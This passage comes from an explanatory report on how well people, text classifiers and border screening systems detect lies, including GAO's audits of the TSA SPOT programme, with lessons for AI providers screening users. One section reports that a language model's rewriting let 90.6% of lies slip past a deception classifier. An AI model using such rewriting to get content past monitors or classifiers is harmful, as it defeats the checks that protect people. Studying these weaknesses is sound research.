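Even the strongest of these cues is weak. Suppose a judge sees one lie and one truth, and picks the less detailed statement as the lie. With a difference in detail of d = 0.30 and bell-shaped distributions, the judge would be right about 58% of the time. A judge who relied on eye contact, which people all over the world regard as revealing, would be right about 50% of the time.

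Only detail and uncertain wording could help someone reading a typed conversation. Their value there is doubtful, because the experiments measured detail in people's accounts of what they had seen, done or thought. A user who asks a chatbot to find a bug in code has given no such account, and honest users are often terse.

### Do judges use the wrong cues?

A second explanation for the 54% is that useful cues exist but people look for the wrong ones. A survey in 58 countries seemed to support this. In 51 of them, the most commonly reported belief was that liars give themselves away with their eyes.

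*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared the cues people say they use to detect lies with the cues that influence their verdicts. It correlated 66 cues with judges' decisions across 153 samples of speakers. Eye contact, which people say they look for, had little influence (a correlation of −0.15 with a verdict of "lying"). Verdicts of lying were more strongly correlated with speakers seeming incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49), or telling implausible stories (0.47). People apparently do not know how they reach their verdicts, so an AI company should be cautious about a reviewer's explanation of why a conversation looked suspicious.

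To separate bad cues from bad judgement, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study how people infer something they cannot see from imperfect signs. It breaks the correlation between verdicts and actual lies into three factors:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of verdicts × match

The first factor is how well the best statistical combination of cues predicts whether someone is lying. The second is how well cues predict what judges will decide, and it falls if judges use cues inconsistently. The match is the correlation between those two sets of predictions, and it falls if judges rely on the wrong cues or weigh them badly. The pooled estimates were:

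0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

If judges chose cues perfectly, the last factor would rise to 1, but accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to about 0.23. If they also became perfectly consistent, accuracy would reach 0.36, the maximum possible with the information in these cues. The first factor averages 0.80 in other fields where researchers have applied the lens model, such as medical judgement.

The match of 0.93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other three numbers, which came from different sets of studies. They also assumed that the errors in predicting lies were unrelated to the errors in predicting verdicts. If those errors were related as closely as is usual in other fields, the match would be between 0.73 and 0.86. Wrong cues would then matter somewhat more, but weak cues would still be the main problem, so a better checklist could give an AI company's reviewers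 only limited help.

### Even the weak cues may be exaggerated

Published estimates of how much behavioural cues differ between lies and truths have shrunk as evidence has accumulated. An analysis in 1981 found a difference in vocal pitch of 2.26 standard deviations, which would make pitch a very accurate lie detector, but by 2003 the estimate was 0.21. The estimate for pupil dilation fell from 1.49 to 0.39. Levine also found estimates that rose when analysts used less evidence. For hand movements, an analysis of 29 studies put the effect at zero, but a later analysis of only five put it at 0.38.

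Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulations to investigate how research could overstate the strength of cues to deception. He concluded that publication bias, small numbers of estimates and low statistical power may have made many cues look much stronger than they are, and that it is impossible to tell from the existing literature whether any particular cue is real.

In an experiment with 20 liars and 20 truth-tellers, a difference between the groups has to be at least 0.64 standard deviations to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the true difference is 0.1 standard deviations, most such experiments will find nothing significant, and researchers may not publish them. The few that do find a significant difference will overstate the cue at least sixfold. Another weakness is that speakers differ from each other more than judges do (Levine and colleagues,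 2021). An experiment with thousands of judges but only a few speakers can therefore produce a result that is peculiar to those speakers.

Some researchers, including the psychologist Paul Ekman, object that laboratory lies are too trivial to produce strong cues. Ekman argues that liars involuntarily show emotion when the stakes are high. Levine replies that this reasoning is circular if the only evidence of low stakes is the absence of cues. Bond and DePaulo's results on stakes are mixed. Within experiments that varied speakers' motivation, judges were slightly better at distinguishing motivated speakers' lies from their truths (d = 0.17), but across studies accuracy was about the same for motivated and unmotivated speakers.

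A more direct test used public appeals in cases where the person pleading might be the murderer. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues had reported that a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative language together predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, the signs did not appear to work when ten Brinke tested them on new cases. A combination of cues that fits past cases may partly reflect coincidences in those cases. An AI company that derives warning signs from a few notorious users could have the same problem, so it should test the signs on users whose behaviour was not used to choose them.

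### Professionals, confidence and training

Professionals such as police officers, judges, customs officials and psychiatrists appear to detect lies about as accurately as students and other lay people. In 19 studies where both groups judged the same statements, lay people were more accurate by 0.025 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Across the whole literature, professionals averaged 54.5% and others 53.3%, but this difference disappeared when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other features of the studies. Professionals believed 52% of speakers, and others believed 56%. Experience may fail to improve accuracy because officers, like reviewers at AI companies, seldom learn who was lying.

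Judges' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. In *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997) pooled 18 samples and found a correlation of 0.04 between the two, which did not differ significantly from zero. Judges tended to be more confident when they believed a statement, whether or not it was true. On this evidence, a company that reported only the users its reviewers felt sure about would report fewer people, but would have no good reason to think those reports more accurate.

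Hartwig and Bond report that training people in cues to lying has improved their accuracy only slightly or not at all. They think this is because judges already use roughly the right cues, so a course has little to correct. In one experiment, accuracy improved slightly whether people were taught genuine cues or cues unrelated to lying. Perhaps any course makes people pay closer attention. To show that a course's content helps, a company would need to compare its trained reviewers with reviewers who took a sham course, not just with untrained ones.

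### Lies about future plans

In most of these experiments, a speaker lies about what he did, saw or believes. A security officer cares more about what a traveller is going to do, and so does a company deciding whether a user plans an attack. Experiments on false intentions are therefore the closest to screening, but there are few of them, and they began only recently. *Lying About Flying: The First Experiment to Detect False Intent*, by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, dates from 2011.

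Researchers usually have every participant plan something, then stop them before they can carry it out. In *Episodic Future Thought* (2011), Granhag and Knieps had some participants plan a harmless errand and others plan a mock crime, with a harmless errand as their cover story. An interviewer then asked both groups what they were about to do. More truth-tellers than liars said planning had brought a mental image to mind, presumably because liars had not seriously imagined running the errand.

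Vrij and colleagues asked passengers in an airport departure hall either to tell the truth or to lie about their upcoming trip. The lies were about as detailed as the truths, but sounded less plausible. Cues that reveal lies about the past may therefore not reveal lies about the future. Someone describing a real event can draw on memories that a liar has to invent, but nobody has memories of a trip that has not happened. A careless honest traveller may have fewer details to offer than a liar who has rehearsed.

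These results come from a few laboratories and small samples, and they do not provide a likelihood ratio that an airport or AI company could safely use. The participants had no hostile intent because they were following instructions, and those playing criminals knew that nothing would happen if they were caught. Real attackers may have thought about their cover story for months, or may not need one.

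### Questioning people instead of watching them

The best evidence against pessimism about human judges comes from experiments in which the judges could ask questions. If the cues to lying are weak, an interviewer can try to strengthen them. One method is to ask people to tell their story in reverse order, on the theory that lying already takes mental effort, so liars will cope less well with an extra demand. Hartwig and Bond cite an experiment in which this made lies easier to detect.

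Another method is to withhold evidence at the start of an interview. In a mock theft, both innocent and guilty participants touched a briefcase, and the guilty also stole a wallet from it. When interviewers began by revealing that they had found fingerprints on the briefcase, everyone offered a plausible excuse and observers could not tell who was lying. When interviewers instead began by asking whether the person had seen or touched a briefcase, many of the guilty denied having been near it, which contradicted the fingerprints.

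In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006), Hartwig and colleagues trained some police trainees in this technique before they questioned mock suspects. The trained interviewers judged 85% of suspects correctly, against 56% for the untrained. If the trained interviewers erred equally often with liars and truth-tellers, their verdicts had a likelihood ratio of nearly 6, compared with 1.23 for people who only watch. They did better because they had independent evidence and got liars to contradict it, so the result is consistent with the finding that behavioural cues are weak.

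Ormerod and Dando's *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2015) tested structured questioning under more realistic conditions. The researchers recruited about 200 people to pass through security at international airports with false accounts of who they were and why they were travelling. They made up only about one in a thousand passengers, so agents could not assume, as laboratory judges can, that half the people they saw were lying. The researchers randomly assigned agents either to look for suspicious behaviour or to use a method called Controlled Cognitive Engagement.

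An agent using the method starts with a friendly, neutral conversation and asks open questions about the traveller's life or journey. The agent then tests an answer by asking about something a truthful person should know but a liar may not have prepared. If a woman says she works at a hospital, for example, the agent might ask how she gets there from the nearest station. Agents using this method detected 66% of the mock passengers, while those who looked for suspicious behaviour detected fewer than 5%.

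The comparison is strong evidence that questioning finds more liars than watching does, because the trial was randomised, it took place in working airports, and the researchers knew which mock passengers were lying. It is weaker evidence about how well the method would find attackers, because the mock passengers were lying on instruction and faced no danger. Ormerod and Dando had also developed the method they were testing, so independent trials would be valuable.

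The 66% is the share of liars the method caught (its sensitivity), not the share of flagged passengers who were lying (its precision). If one passenger in a thousand lied and the method wrongly flagged 1% of honest passengers, about 6% of those flagged would be liars. Precision would be far lower for real attackers, who are much rarer. The method detects false accounts, so it would do little against an attacker who tells the truth about his name, job and destination.

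An AI provider can question users with little extra effort, because the model is already talking to them. When someone claims to be testing a client's network, the model can ask what the contract covers and whom to notify about a serious flaw. But unlike a traveller, who has to answer an agent at once, a user can take an hour, search the web or ask another chatbot to compose a convincing reply. A provider therefore needs outside evidence to check the answers against, just as the police trainees had fingerprints to compare with a suspect's story.

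## Experiments on machines that detect deception

People are bad at detecting lies, mainly because the cues are weak. A computer might do better, since it can weigh hundreds of weak cues at once and apply the same weights every time. To build a lie detector for text, researchers collect statements they have reason to think are truthful or deceptive, turn each one into numbers, and train a model to predict which it is. The numbers may be counts of certain kinds of words, or an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning.

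*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of this work. The review found 289 reports describing 6,136 models, 3,653 of which had enough information to pool. Average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), adjusted to a test in which half the statements are lies.

An accuracy of 74.4% is far better than the 54% that unaided people achieve. If a model with this accuracy errs equally often on lies and truths, its likelihood ratio is 74.4 / 25.6, or about 2.9, compared with 1.23 for a human judge. A flag from it would raise the chance that someone is lying from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 345. The comparison favours the machines somewhat, because most of them had trained on labelled statements from the same collection, while the people judged each speaker with no such preparation.

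Having people review a deception model's judgements does not reliably improve the results. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement made an accurate model perform worse, and others in which people relied too heavily on the model's advice. An AI company that has staff review its classifier's flags should therefore test whether the combination performs better than the classifier alone.

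The results behind the 74.4% average also varied greatly. About 99.6% of that variation came from real differences between studies and datasets rather than chance in sampling, so nobody can tell from the average how well a particular classifier will do on a particular population.

### Accuracy when one class is rare

Most real populations contain far more truths than lies. Average accuracy rose to 77% when 60% of a test set belonged to one class, and to 83.6% when 90% did. But in the second case, the average model did worse than a program that always gives the more common answer without reading the text, which would be right 90% of the time.

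The models may still be more useful than that program. If 100 of 1,000 statements are lies and a model is right about 83.6% of both lies and truths, it catches about 84 lies and wrongly flags about 148 truths, for a precision of 36%. The program that always answers "truthful" has a higher accuracy of 90% but catches no lies. Still, the result suggests that these models are not adjusted enough for how rare one class is.

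### Which studies report high accuracy

Loconte and colleagues also estimated how accuracy varies with study design, holding the other recorded features constant. The table gives the most relevant differences, in percentage points.

| Feature of the study | Compared with | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Online experiment | Laboratory or other offline experiment | +18.5 |
| Participants told to lie, but nobody could check what they wrote | Statements that someone could check | +5.7 |
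| Lies inferred from plausible evidence, such as a court's decision | Statements that someone could check | −5.2 |
| Model tested on a different dataset | Model tested on held-back parts of its own dataset | −4.7 |
| Transformer model trained further on lies and truths | Simpler statistical model | +3.5 |
| Embeddings | Counts of words and other simple features | +1.5 |
| Large language model, usually just prompted | Simpler statistical model | −1.2 |

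The choice of data mattered more than the choice of model. Only 36 of the 289 reports (12.46%) had clear, verifiable ground truth, for example because participants described an object or video that the researchers had in front of them. In another 38%, the researchers told people to lie or to be honest and trusted them to comply. But people told to be honest may embellish, and people told to lie often borrow from real experiences.

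About 26% of the reports inferred who was lying, sometimes only from a rater's impression. In the analysis, accuracy with the weakest inferred labels was 12.8%, far below guessing, but nearly all of those labels came from one kind of online data, and Loconte and colleagues warn against taking the figure at face value. A model trained on raters' impressions learns what raters find suspicious, and an AI company runs the same risk if it trains an intent classifier on its reviewers' verdicts.

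Some models may have learned to recognise where a text came from. Fake reviews were the topic of 41.5% of the reports, and a quarter of all reports used the same family of datasets. The genuine reviews in those datasets came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a model can score well by telling travellers from paid workers. Similarly, if a company takes its malicious prompts from hired testers and its innocent prompts from ordinary traffic, its classifier may learn to spot hired testers instead of malicious intent.

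Testing on independent data would expose some of these shortcuts, but researchers did this for only 23.96% of the models. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.7 points, but in some studies it fell to chance when a model moved to a new topic, for example from lies about opinions to lies about intentions. Only three of the 289 reports dealt mainly with lies about future intentions or promises, the kind most relevant to security screeners and AI companies.

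### Why better models have not helped

Large language models brought no gain, which is surprising because they are much better than older software at almost every other task involving text. One reason may be that researchers mostly just asked them whether a statement was a lie, without training them on examples. Smaller transformer models trained for the task did slightly better than simple statistics.

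The evidence on large language models comes from only 12 reports. The review covers work published through 2025, so it does not include the much stronger models released since. Researchers should repeat the tests with those models, but a more capable model can help only if the text contains evidence that the earlier ones missed.

Loconte and colleagues point out that quite different methods of detecting lies have similar accuracy. Analysts who score statements by hand for features such as sensory detail reach about 70%, and interviewers who make lying more mentally demanding reach about 71%. From this, the researchers infer that accuracy in detecting lies from words has a ceiling of 70% to 75%.

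The agreement between methods suggests a ceiling on accuracy, but the methods share some flaws. Many studies of the hand-scored methods used small samples and tested a scoring rule on the same statements used to devise it, which inflates the measured accuracy. "Ceiling" is also a strong word for an average across varied studies, many of which reported higher figures.

### Whether better data would raise the ceiling

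Loconte and colleagues blame much of the ceiling on how researchers work. They point to the doubtful labels and to the narrow range of studies, 64% of which looked at outright fabrication and 82% at English. They propose one large multilingual collection of lies and truths, shared competitions where many teams work on the same data, and a general model of deception that others could adapt. They also suggest that researchers collect test data only after freezing the trained model.

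Cleaner labels could raise measured accuracy quite a lot. Let a be a model's real accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong, with the two kinds of error independent. The model appears right when it is right and the label is too, or when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 80% and e = 10%, measured accuracy is 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%, so a model that is actually right 80% of the time would appear to be at the ceiling.

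But better data could also lower the figure. Accuracy was higher for statements that nobody could check, and much higher in online experiments than in offline ones, where the estimate was only 62% (with a wide margin of error). If part of the present 74.4% comes from shortcuts, removing them would show that the achievable accuracy is lower. Three recent studies each removed something that had made lies easy to find.

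### Arguing for what one does not believe

A speaker can believe a false statement or disbelieve a true one, but most deception research does not separate a statement's truth from the speaker's belief in it. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) does, counting a text as deceptive only if its writer did not believe what it argued.

The researchers built three collections, two in German and one in English, totalling about 2,800 texts. For the two later collections, each participant chose a statement that they strongly believed, explained why they believed it, and then wrote one argument for it and one for its opposite. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that their texts would appear in a public forum. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted the participant's belief, even if its conclusion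 was true. For example, a participant who believed that camels store water in their humps was being deceptive when they argued, correctly, that the humps store fat.

None of the usual verbal cues had a significant correlation with deception in any of the three collections. Some cues did in four older English collections, but the correlations were weak and the useful cues varied by collection. For instance, wording that software rated as "authentic" correlated with honesty in opinions but with lying in accounts of personal plans.

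Models did no better than the cues. Trained models reached F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8 on one of the older collections, which contained opinions on subjects such as abortion, but scored close to 0.5 on the new collections. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and guessing gives about 0.5. Prompted language models mostly reached 0.53 to 0.57 at best, and larger ones such as GPT-4o were not noticeably better than smaller ones. With a simple prompt, they classified most texts as truthful, and their explanations often used factual accuracy as a sign of honesty, although the prompt had told them to put intention first.

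The topics were harmless, and arguing a side on request is more like a school debate than like lying to the police. Velutharambath and colleagues accept that lies with more at stake may leave clearer traces. The study still shows that a fluent, persuasive text can be insincere without leaving any sign that current methods can detect. A user who gives a chatbot a false reason for a request is also writing to persuade, usually in a sentence or two.

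### Lies inside a true story

Outside the laboratory, people often lie by changing the important part of a true story. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) asked 1,042 people to write an honest account of something that had happened to them, such as a car accident or a job interview. Each person also wrote a version altered for gain, for example by exaggerating the damage to claim more money, and then marked the lies in it.

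On average, a deceptive account contained five lies, which made up about a third of its words. Participants based 36% of the lies on their own past experiences. The best of eight models, a language model the researchers had trained on such accounts, was right 64% of the time. It caught 73% of the deceptive accounts but also flagged 45% of the honest ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

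A lie detector from an earlier study was right 56% of the time on these accounts, compared with 79% on three other datasets. The best model was more often correct about texts that contained more lies, as one would expect if the true parts conceal the false ones.

The design probably overstates some differences and hides others. Participants were told to lie and knew they had to add false details, which may be why the deceptive versions were longer. But the design is fairly close to a case that an AI provider is likely to face. A user who works in computer security may describe his job accurately and lie only about whether a server's owner has agreed to a test. Nearly everything he writes is true, but the request is legitimate only if the owner has agreed.

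### Rewritten lies

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone rewrites a statement to mislead a lie detector. The detector was a text classifier with 78% accuracy and an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing. People and a language model each rewrote statements that the classifier had labelled correctly and with high confidence.

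The language model was much better than people at disguising lies. Its rewriting got 90.6% of lies past the classifier, against 52.7% for people. But it rarely made a truth look like a lie (4.2%, against 52.2% for people), so the area fell only to 0.77 after its rewriting, compared with 0.59 after rewriting by people.

Even a request to paraphrase that did not mention deception caused the classifier to accept 35.4% of the lies it had previously caught. Some of the drop in detection would occur anyway, because the researchers had picked statements on which the classifier was unusually confident. The conditions were also easier than most real users would face, and the experiment covered only one classifier. Still, ordinary people now use chatbots to polish their writing, so a classifier that relies on style may judge the same claim differently depending on who edited it.

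### Machines that screen travellers

Governments have mostly wanted lie detectors that monitor the body. Three projects, two in the United States and one in the European Union, tried to screen travellers automatically.

The Department of Homeland Security began Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST) in 2008 to pick out people with hostile intent at checkpoints. Its sensors measured signals such as pupil size, heart rate, breathing and body movement. Defense Daily reports that the sensors worked from several feet away in early experiments. An algorithm was meant to combine the signals and recommend whom to screen further.

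The tests needed people with hostile intent, so the researchers assigned it to volunteers. In These Times' *Uncle Sam's 'Mal-intent'* describes a 2008 trial that gave each volunteer one of three roles: no mal-intent, mal-intent without a device, or mal-intent with smuggling. *Homeland Security Department Testing "Pre-Crime" Detector*, holy_calamity's summary of a New Scientist report, cites a Homeland Security spokesman who put accuracy in a trial with 140 volunteers at about 78% for mal-intent and 80% for deception. A later fact sheet, which the privacy group EPIC (2011) obtained from the department, lists four studies and two demonstrations with a total of more than 800 participants. It reports a best result of 81%, achieved in the laboratory with sensors that touched the skin, and states that the system "needs to mature" before use.

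None of these figures comes with a separate false positive rate. If the 81% accuracy held for harmless travellers too, a checkpoint would wrongly flag 190,000 of every million. The accuracy was also measured on volunteers playing a part, whose pulse may have risen because they were trying to follow instructions or wanted to do well.

The department wanted a more realistic test, so for early 2011 it planned to recruit between 100 and 200 people with food service experience, hire them for what they understood to be a one-day VIP event, and assign some of them to a "malintent" condition. Weinberger, in *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S*, reported that a first round of field tests had taken place at an undisclosed site in the north-east. According to EPIC, the department confirmed a test but refused to release the results. EPIC noticed new contracts for the programme in 2014.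 The department never announced that FAST had gone into use at a checkpoint.

**AVATAR.** Researchers at the University of Arizona developed the Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time (AVATAR) with funding from the same department. It is a kiosk in which an animated border officer asks questions while sensors record the traveller's voice, eye movements and face. The developers tested it on volunteers in mock-crime experiments, on European border guards playing travellers, and at a border crossing in Nogales, Arizona, and an airport in Bucharest. Aaron Elkins, one of the developers, told CNBC in 2018 that it detected deception 60% to 75% of the time, and sometimes 80%. The trials at real borders could show that travellers would use a kiosk but could not establish its accuracy, because nobody knew which travellers were lying. Canada's border agency tested AVATAR in 2016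 but did not take it further.

**iBorderCtrl.** The European Union spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl between 2016 and 2019. Travellers were to answer an animated border guard's questions through a webcam before their journey, while software looked for tiny facial movements that its designers associated with lying. A high score would mean closer questioning at the border. In the main published test, 32 volunteers role-played honest or deceptive travellers. The developers, at Manchester Metropolitan University, reported that the software correctly identified about 74% of lies and 76% of truths when tested on people outside its training data.

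Those error rates give a likelihood ratio of about 3, but with so few volunteers, a handful of unusual faces could change that ratio substantially. The project also ran pilots with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. When a reporter for The Intercept took the test in 2019 and answered honestly, the software judged four of her 16 answers to be false. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents, and the EU's courts granted him access to only some of them. The project ended without producing a system that border guards use.

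All three projects reported results in roughly the same range as the text classifiers. Their results are less credible because the samples were small, the developers ran most of the tests, and experiments on human judges give little support to the idea that lies can be read from the face and body.

### Lying and meaning harm

A text classifier would detect lies better than a reviewer's intuition would. But an AI provider wants to know which users mean harm, and lie detection helps with that only to the extent that attackers lie more than other users do.

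Suppose a share h of attackers lie about their purpose, and a share i of innocent users do. If a lie detector flags a share s of lies and a share f of truths, its likelihood ratio for hostile intent is:

(hs + (1 − h)f) / (is + (1 − i)f)

The table uses 5% for i because people with harmless aims also invent reasons. A worried parent may claim to be a nurse to get a fuller answer about an overdose. All the shares are hypothetical.

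| Attackers who lie | Likelihood ratio, detector right 74.4% of the time | Likelihood ratio, perfect lie detector |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 | 20 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 10 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 |

If attackers lie no more often than anyone else, even a perfect lie detector provides no evidence of hostile intent. If half of them lie, a detector with today's accuracy gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which would raise a user's odds of being an attacker from one in a million to only 1.8 in a million.

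How often attackers lie to chatbots is an open question, and the answer probably depends on the provider's policy. Attackers have no need to invent a cover story unless the model refuses unexplained requests. Some may not think to hide anything. A man who tells a chatbot that he hates his former boss and wants to know when she leaves the office may be telling the truth, in which case even a perfect lie detector would not flag him.

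## The audits of the US airport behaviour detection programme

For more than a decade, TSA officers in the SPOT programme watched real passengers for signs of hostile intent, on a scale that no experiment could match. GAO audited the programme in 2010, 2013 and 2017 but could not establish whether it had caught a single terrorist. The reasons it could not are useful to anyone who hopes to validate a screener with records from its everyday use.

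### How SPOT worked

TSA piloted SPOT at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004 to test whether officers could carry out the procedure. The pilot was not designed to show whether they found dangerous passengers. TSA began deploying full-time officers in November 2006, and by fiscal year 2012 about 3,000 of them worked at 176 airports. An estimated 1.3 billion people passed through those airports' checkpoints in two years. According to GAO, TSA spent about $900 million on SPOT from 2007 to 2012, mostly on staff.

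Officers worked in pairs and watched the average passenger for less than 30 seconds. They compared each passenger's behaviour with what was normal at that checkpoint and added up points for any of 94 cues. If both officers agreed that a passenger had passed a first threshold, even if they had noticed different cues, they searched and talked to him.

The officers kept adding points during the search. If the total passed a second, higher threshold, or if the search turned up something like a forged passport, they called the police. The police could decline to come, or they could question the passenger, check his criminal record, arrest him or let him go.

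Officers needed a year's experience as ordinary screeners or in similar work, then took four days of classes and three days of on-the-job training. They had to memorise every cue and its point value. David Givens, whom TSA named as its main source for the nonverbal cues, told GAO that most people would find it difficult to look for more than nine cues at once. He did not know which cues TSA had chosen, and TSA had not asked him to review them.

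TSA used professional judgement to assign points to each cue, hoping the points would make officers more objective. Ideally, a cue's points would reflect its likelihood ratio, but TSA deployed SPOT without validating the cues or the points.

TSA said it had drawn on successful programmes elsewhere, particularly that of the Israeli airline El Al. But El Al's officers interview every passenger, do not use a points system, and may single people out for questioning partly because of their nationality, ethnicity or religion. It carried about 3.6 million passengers in 2008. Its record is weak evidence about a programme whose officers watch hundreds of millions of people a year and question very few of them.

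### The comparison with random searches

TSA told GAO that it deployed SPOT before validating it because other security measures might miss some threats. TSA also said that nobody had rigorously validated any other large screening programme of this kind. The Department of Homeland Security hired a contractor in 2007 to test SPOT and published the results in April 2011.

The main test ran at 43 airports from December 2009 to October 2010. Officers searched 23,265 passengers selected with SPOT and 71,589 whom they were supposed to have selected at random. The researchers counted the "high-risk" passengers in each group, meaning those who had fraudulent documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, and those whom the police arrested. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to find a high-risk passenger, depending on which outcome the researchers counted.

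Comparing SPOT with random searches is sensible because the random group provides an estimate of each outcome's base rate, and the SPOT group provides the precision of a flag. If the outcome is rare, precision divided by the base rate is close to the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 52 would be extraordinarily high, given that people who judge whether a stranger is lying by watching them achieve about 1.2.

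GAO obtained the data and broadly reproduced the results, but concluded that these could not show that SPOT worked. Its most damaging criticism was that passengers selected with SPOT usually needed fewer additional points to reach the threshold for calling the police, which made arrests harder to compare. They began the search with enough points to have passed the first threshold, while randomly selected passengers usually began with few or none, and the police threshold was the same for both groups.

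Suppose, using invented numbers, that officers searched a passenger at 6 points and called the police at 10. If two passengers each scored 4 points for nervousness during a bag search, the one selected with SPOT would already have 6 points, so he would reach 10 and officers would call the police. The one selected at random would have only 4 and would be free to board his flight.

This matters because the police can arrest only people they meet. An officer who comes to the checkpoint may check whether the passenger has an outstanding warrant. Even if the same share of each group had warrants, the police would find more of them in the SPOT group because they checked more of its members.

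The reasons for the arrests fit this explanation. Every arrested passenger in the random group had fraudulent documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item. Most of those arrested in the SPOT group had neither, and police arrested them for reasons such as outstanding warrants, public drunkenness, disorderly conduct or suspected illegal entry to the country. When the researchers excluded arrests, SPOT was only "slightly more likely" than random selection to find high-risk passengers. This is hard to reconcile with a lowest ratio of 4, and the public version of the audit, which omits details that TSA considered sensitive, does not explain the difference.

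### Other problems with the comparison

The officers who searched the passengers knew how each one had been selected. They may have searched the randomly selected passengers less thoroughly because they expected to find nothing. The contractor had trained them to treat everyone alike, but could not ensure that they did. One of the department's advisers suggested fixing this by having some officers select the passengers and others search them.

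The airports were not a representative sample. The contractor had proposed drawing a sample from 143 airports, but TSA used 43 whose local officials had decided to take part. It also let the managers choose the checkpoints and times for searching random passengers. The results may therefore not apply to the other airports that used SPOT.

Most of the random searches also took place late in the study. TSA started with 24 airports and added 18 in July 2010, when it realised it would otherwise have too few randomly selected passengers. As a result, 61% of the random searches took place from July to September, compared with 33% of the SPOT searches. If families on summer holidays are less likely to carry forged passports than people who travel in February, the random group would look safer for a reason unrelated to SPOT.

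Some passengers who were supposed to be selected at random were not. At one airport, officers called out a number that came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check for such problems, and visited nine of those only in the last two months.

Some flaws favoured SPOT, but at least one worked against it. Officials at some airports excluded certain types of passengers from the random searches because they thought it unreasonable to search them. GAO describes these passengers as potentially lower-risk, so excluding them would have raised the share of high-risk passengers in the random group and made SPOT look worse by comparison.

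The department's advisory panel of 12 researchers and law enforcement professionals met for one day to review the final results. TSA did not let the panel see the list of cues, the data or the full report, and several members felt this hampered their work. The panel suggested that the contractor move some results to an appendix or drop them. The department nevertheless told GAO that the panel agreed SPOT was "substantially better" than random screening.

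Even a perfect version of this test would have used proxy outcomes such as forged passports and drugs. TSA said it ought to measure the relationship between its high-risk outcomes and actual terrorists, but it had no data on that relationship and did not expect to measure it precisely.

### Cues that seemed to indicate innocence

The 2011 study also examined the cues themselves, using the records of 247,630 passengers whom officers had sent for extra screening since 2006. The researchers checked whether each of 41 cues was associated with any of four outcomes: an arrest, fraudulent documents, a serious prohibited or illegal item, or at least one of these three. They reported that 14 cues were more common among high-risk passengers and that the other 27 had no consistent relationship with any outcome.

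GAO repeated the analysis on the full set of records and found 18 such cues, but it also found 20 cues that were significantly less common among high-risk passengers for at least one outcome. On these figures, officers were adding points for some behaviours that were less common among referred passengers who had forged papers or drugs than among those who did not.

Chance alone would not produce so many associations. Testing 41 cues against four outcomes takes 164 tests, and if no cue had predictive value, about eight of those tests would still be significant at the usual 5% level.

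The way passengers entered the database is a better reason for doubt. It contained only people who had been flagged, nearly all of whom had needed a certain number of points to be flagged. Someone who showed a strong cue could reach the threshold with little else, whereas someone without it needed several weak cues. A weak cue would therefore be more common among flagged passengers who lacked the strong one. It could seem to indicate innocence in these records even if guilty passengers in the queue showed it slightly more often than innocent ones.

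The records were also poor. Officers could enter no more than eight behaviours and six signs of deception for each passenger, so a passenger could have shown cues that were not recorded. TSA's own check of more than 108,000 later referrals found an error rate of about 8%. GAO considered the data too unreliable for this kind of analysis and used them only to test the department's conclusions.

The department replied that GAO's statistical techniques had introduced errors and produced misleading results. GAO answered that it had first split the records in half, as the contractor had, and then analysed them all together because the outcomes were so rare that halving the data hid real associations. This defence is reasonable, but neither method can show how common a cue is among passengers who were not flagged. An AI company that studies only the conversations its classifier has flagged would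 have the same problem.

### What happened to flagged passengers

GAO counted what followed from SPOT referrals in two separate periods. The percentages in the table are shares of the row above.

| | May 2004 to August 2008, all SPOT airports | Fiscal years 2011 and 2012, 49 airports |
|---|---|---|
| Sent for extra screening | 151,943 | about 61,000 |
| Referred to the police | 14,104 (9%) | about 8,700 (14%) |
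| Arrested | 1,083 (8%) | 365 (4%) |

In the later period, police arrested 0.6% of the passengers whom officers had sent for extra screening. If each arrest counted as a correct detection, SPOT's precision would be 0.6%. Its precision for hostile intent is unknown, and these records contain no evidence that it was above zero.

The 1,083 earlier arrests included those of 427 people in the country illegally, 209 with outstanding warrants, 166 with fraudulent documents and 125 with suspected drugs. TSA officials did not tell GAO of any direct link to terrorism or threat to aviation in any of these cases. They said that nobody knew whether SPOT had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist or someone planning terrorism.

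If arrests were the programme's main result, they were expensive. TSA spent about $398 million on SPOT in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. If the 49 airports accounted for three-quarters of that spending, which was roughly their share of SPOT referrals, each arrest cost about $800,000.

TSA could not learn much from the cases that looked more serious. Officials said in 2013 that they had referred 50 to 60 cases to other agencies to investigate for links to terrorism, but GAO found no documents to support the number. TSA supplied three reports about passengers carrying $7,000 to $10,000 in cash, whom the police had questioned and allowed to fly. The other agencies rarely, if ever, told TSA what their investigations found, so if one of those passengers had been financing a terrorist group, the officers who flagged him would probably never have known.

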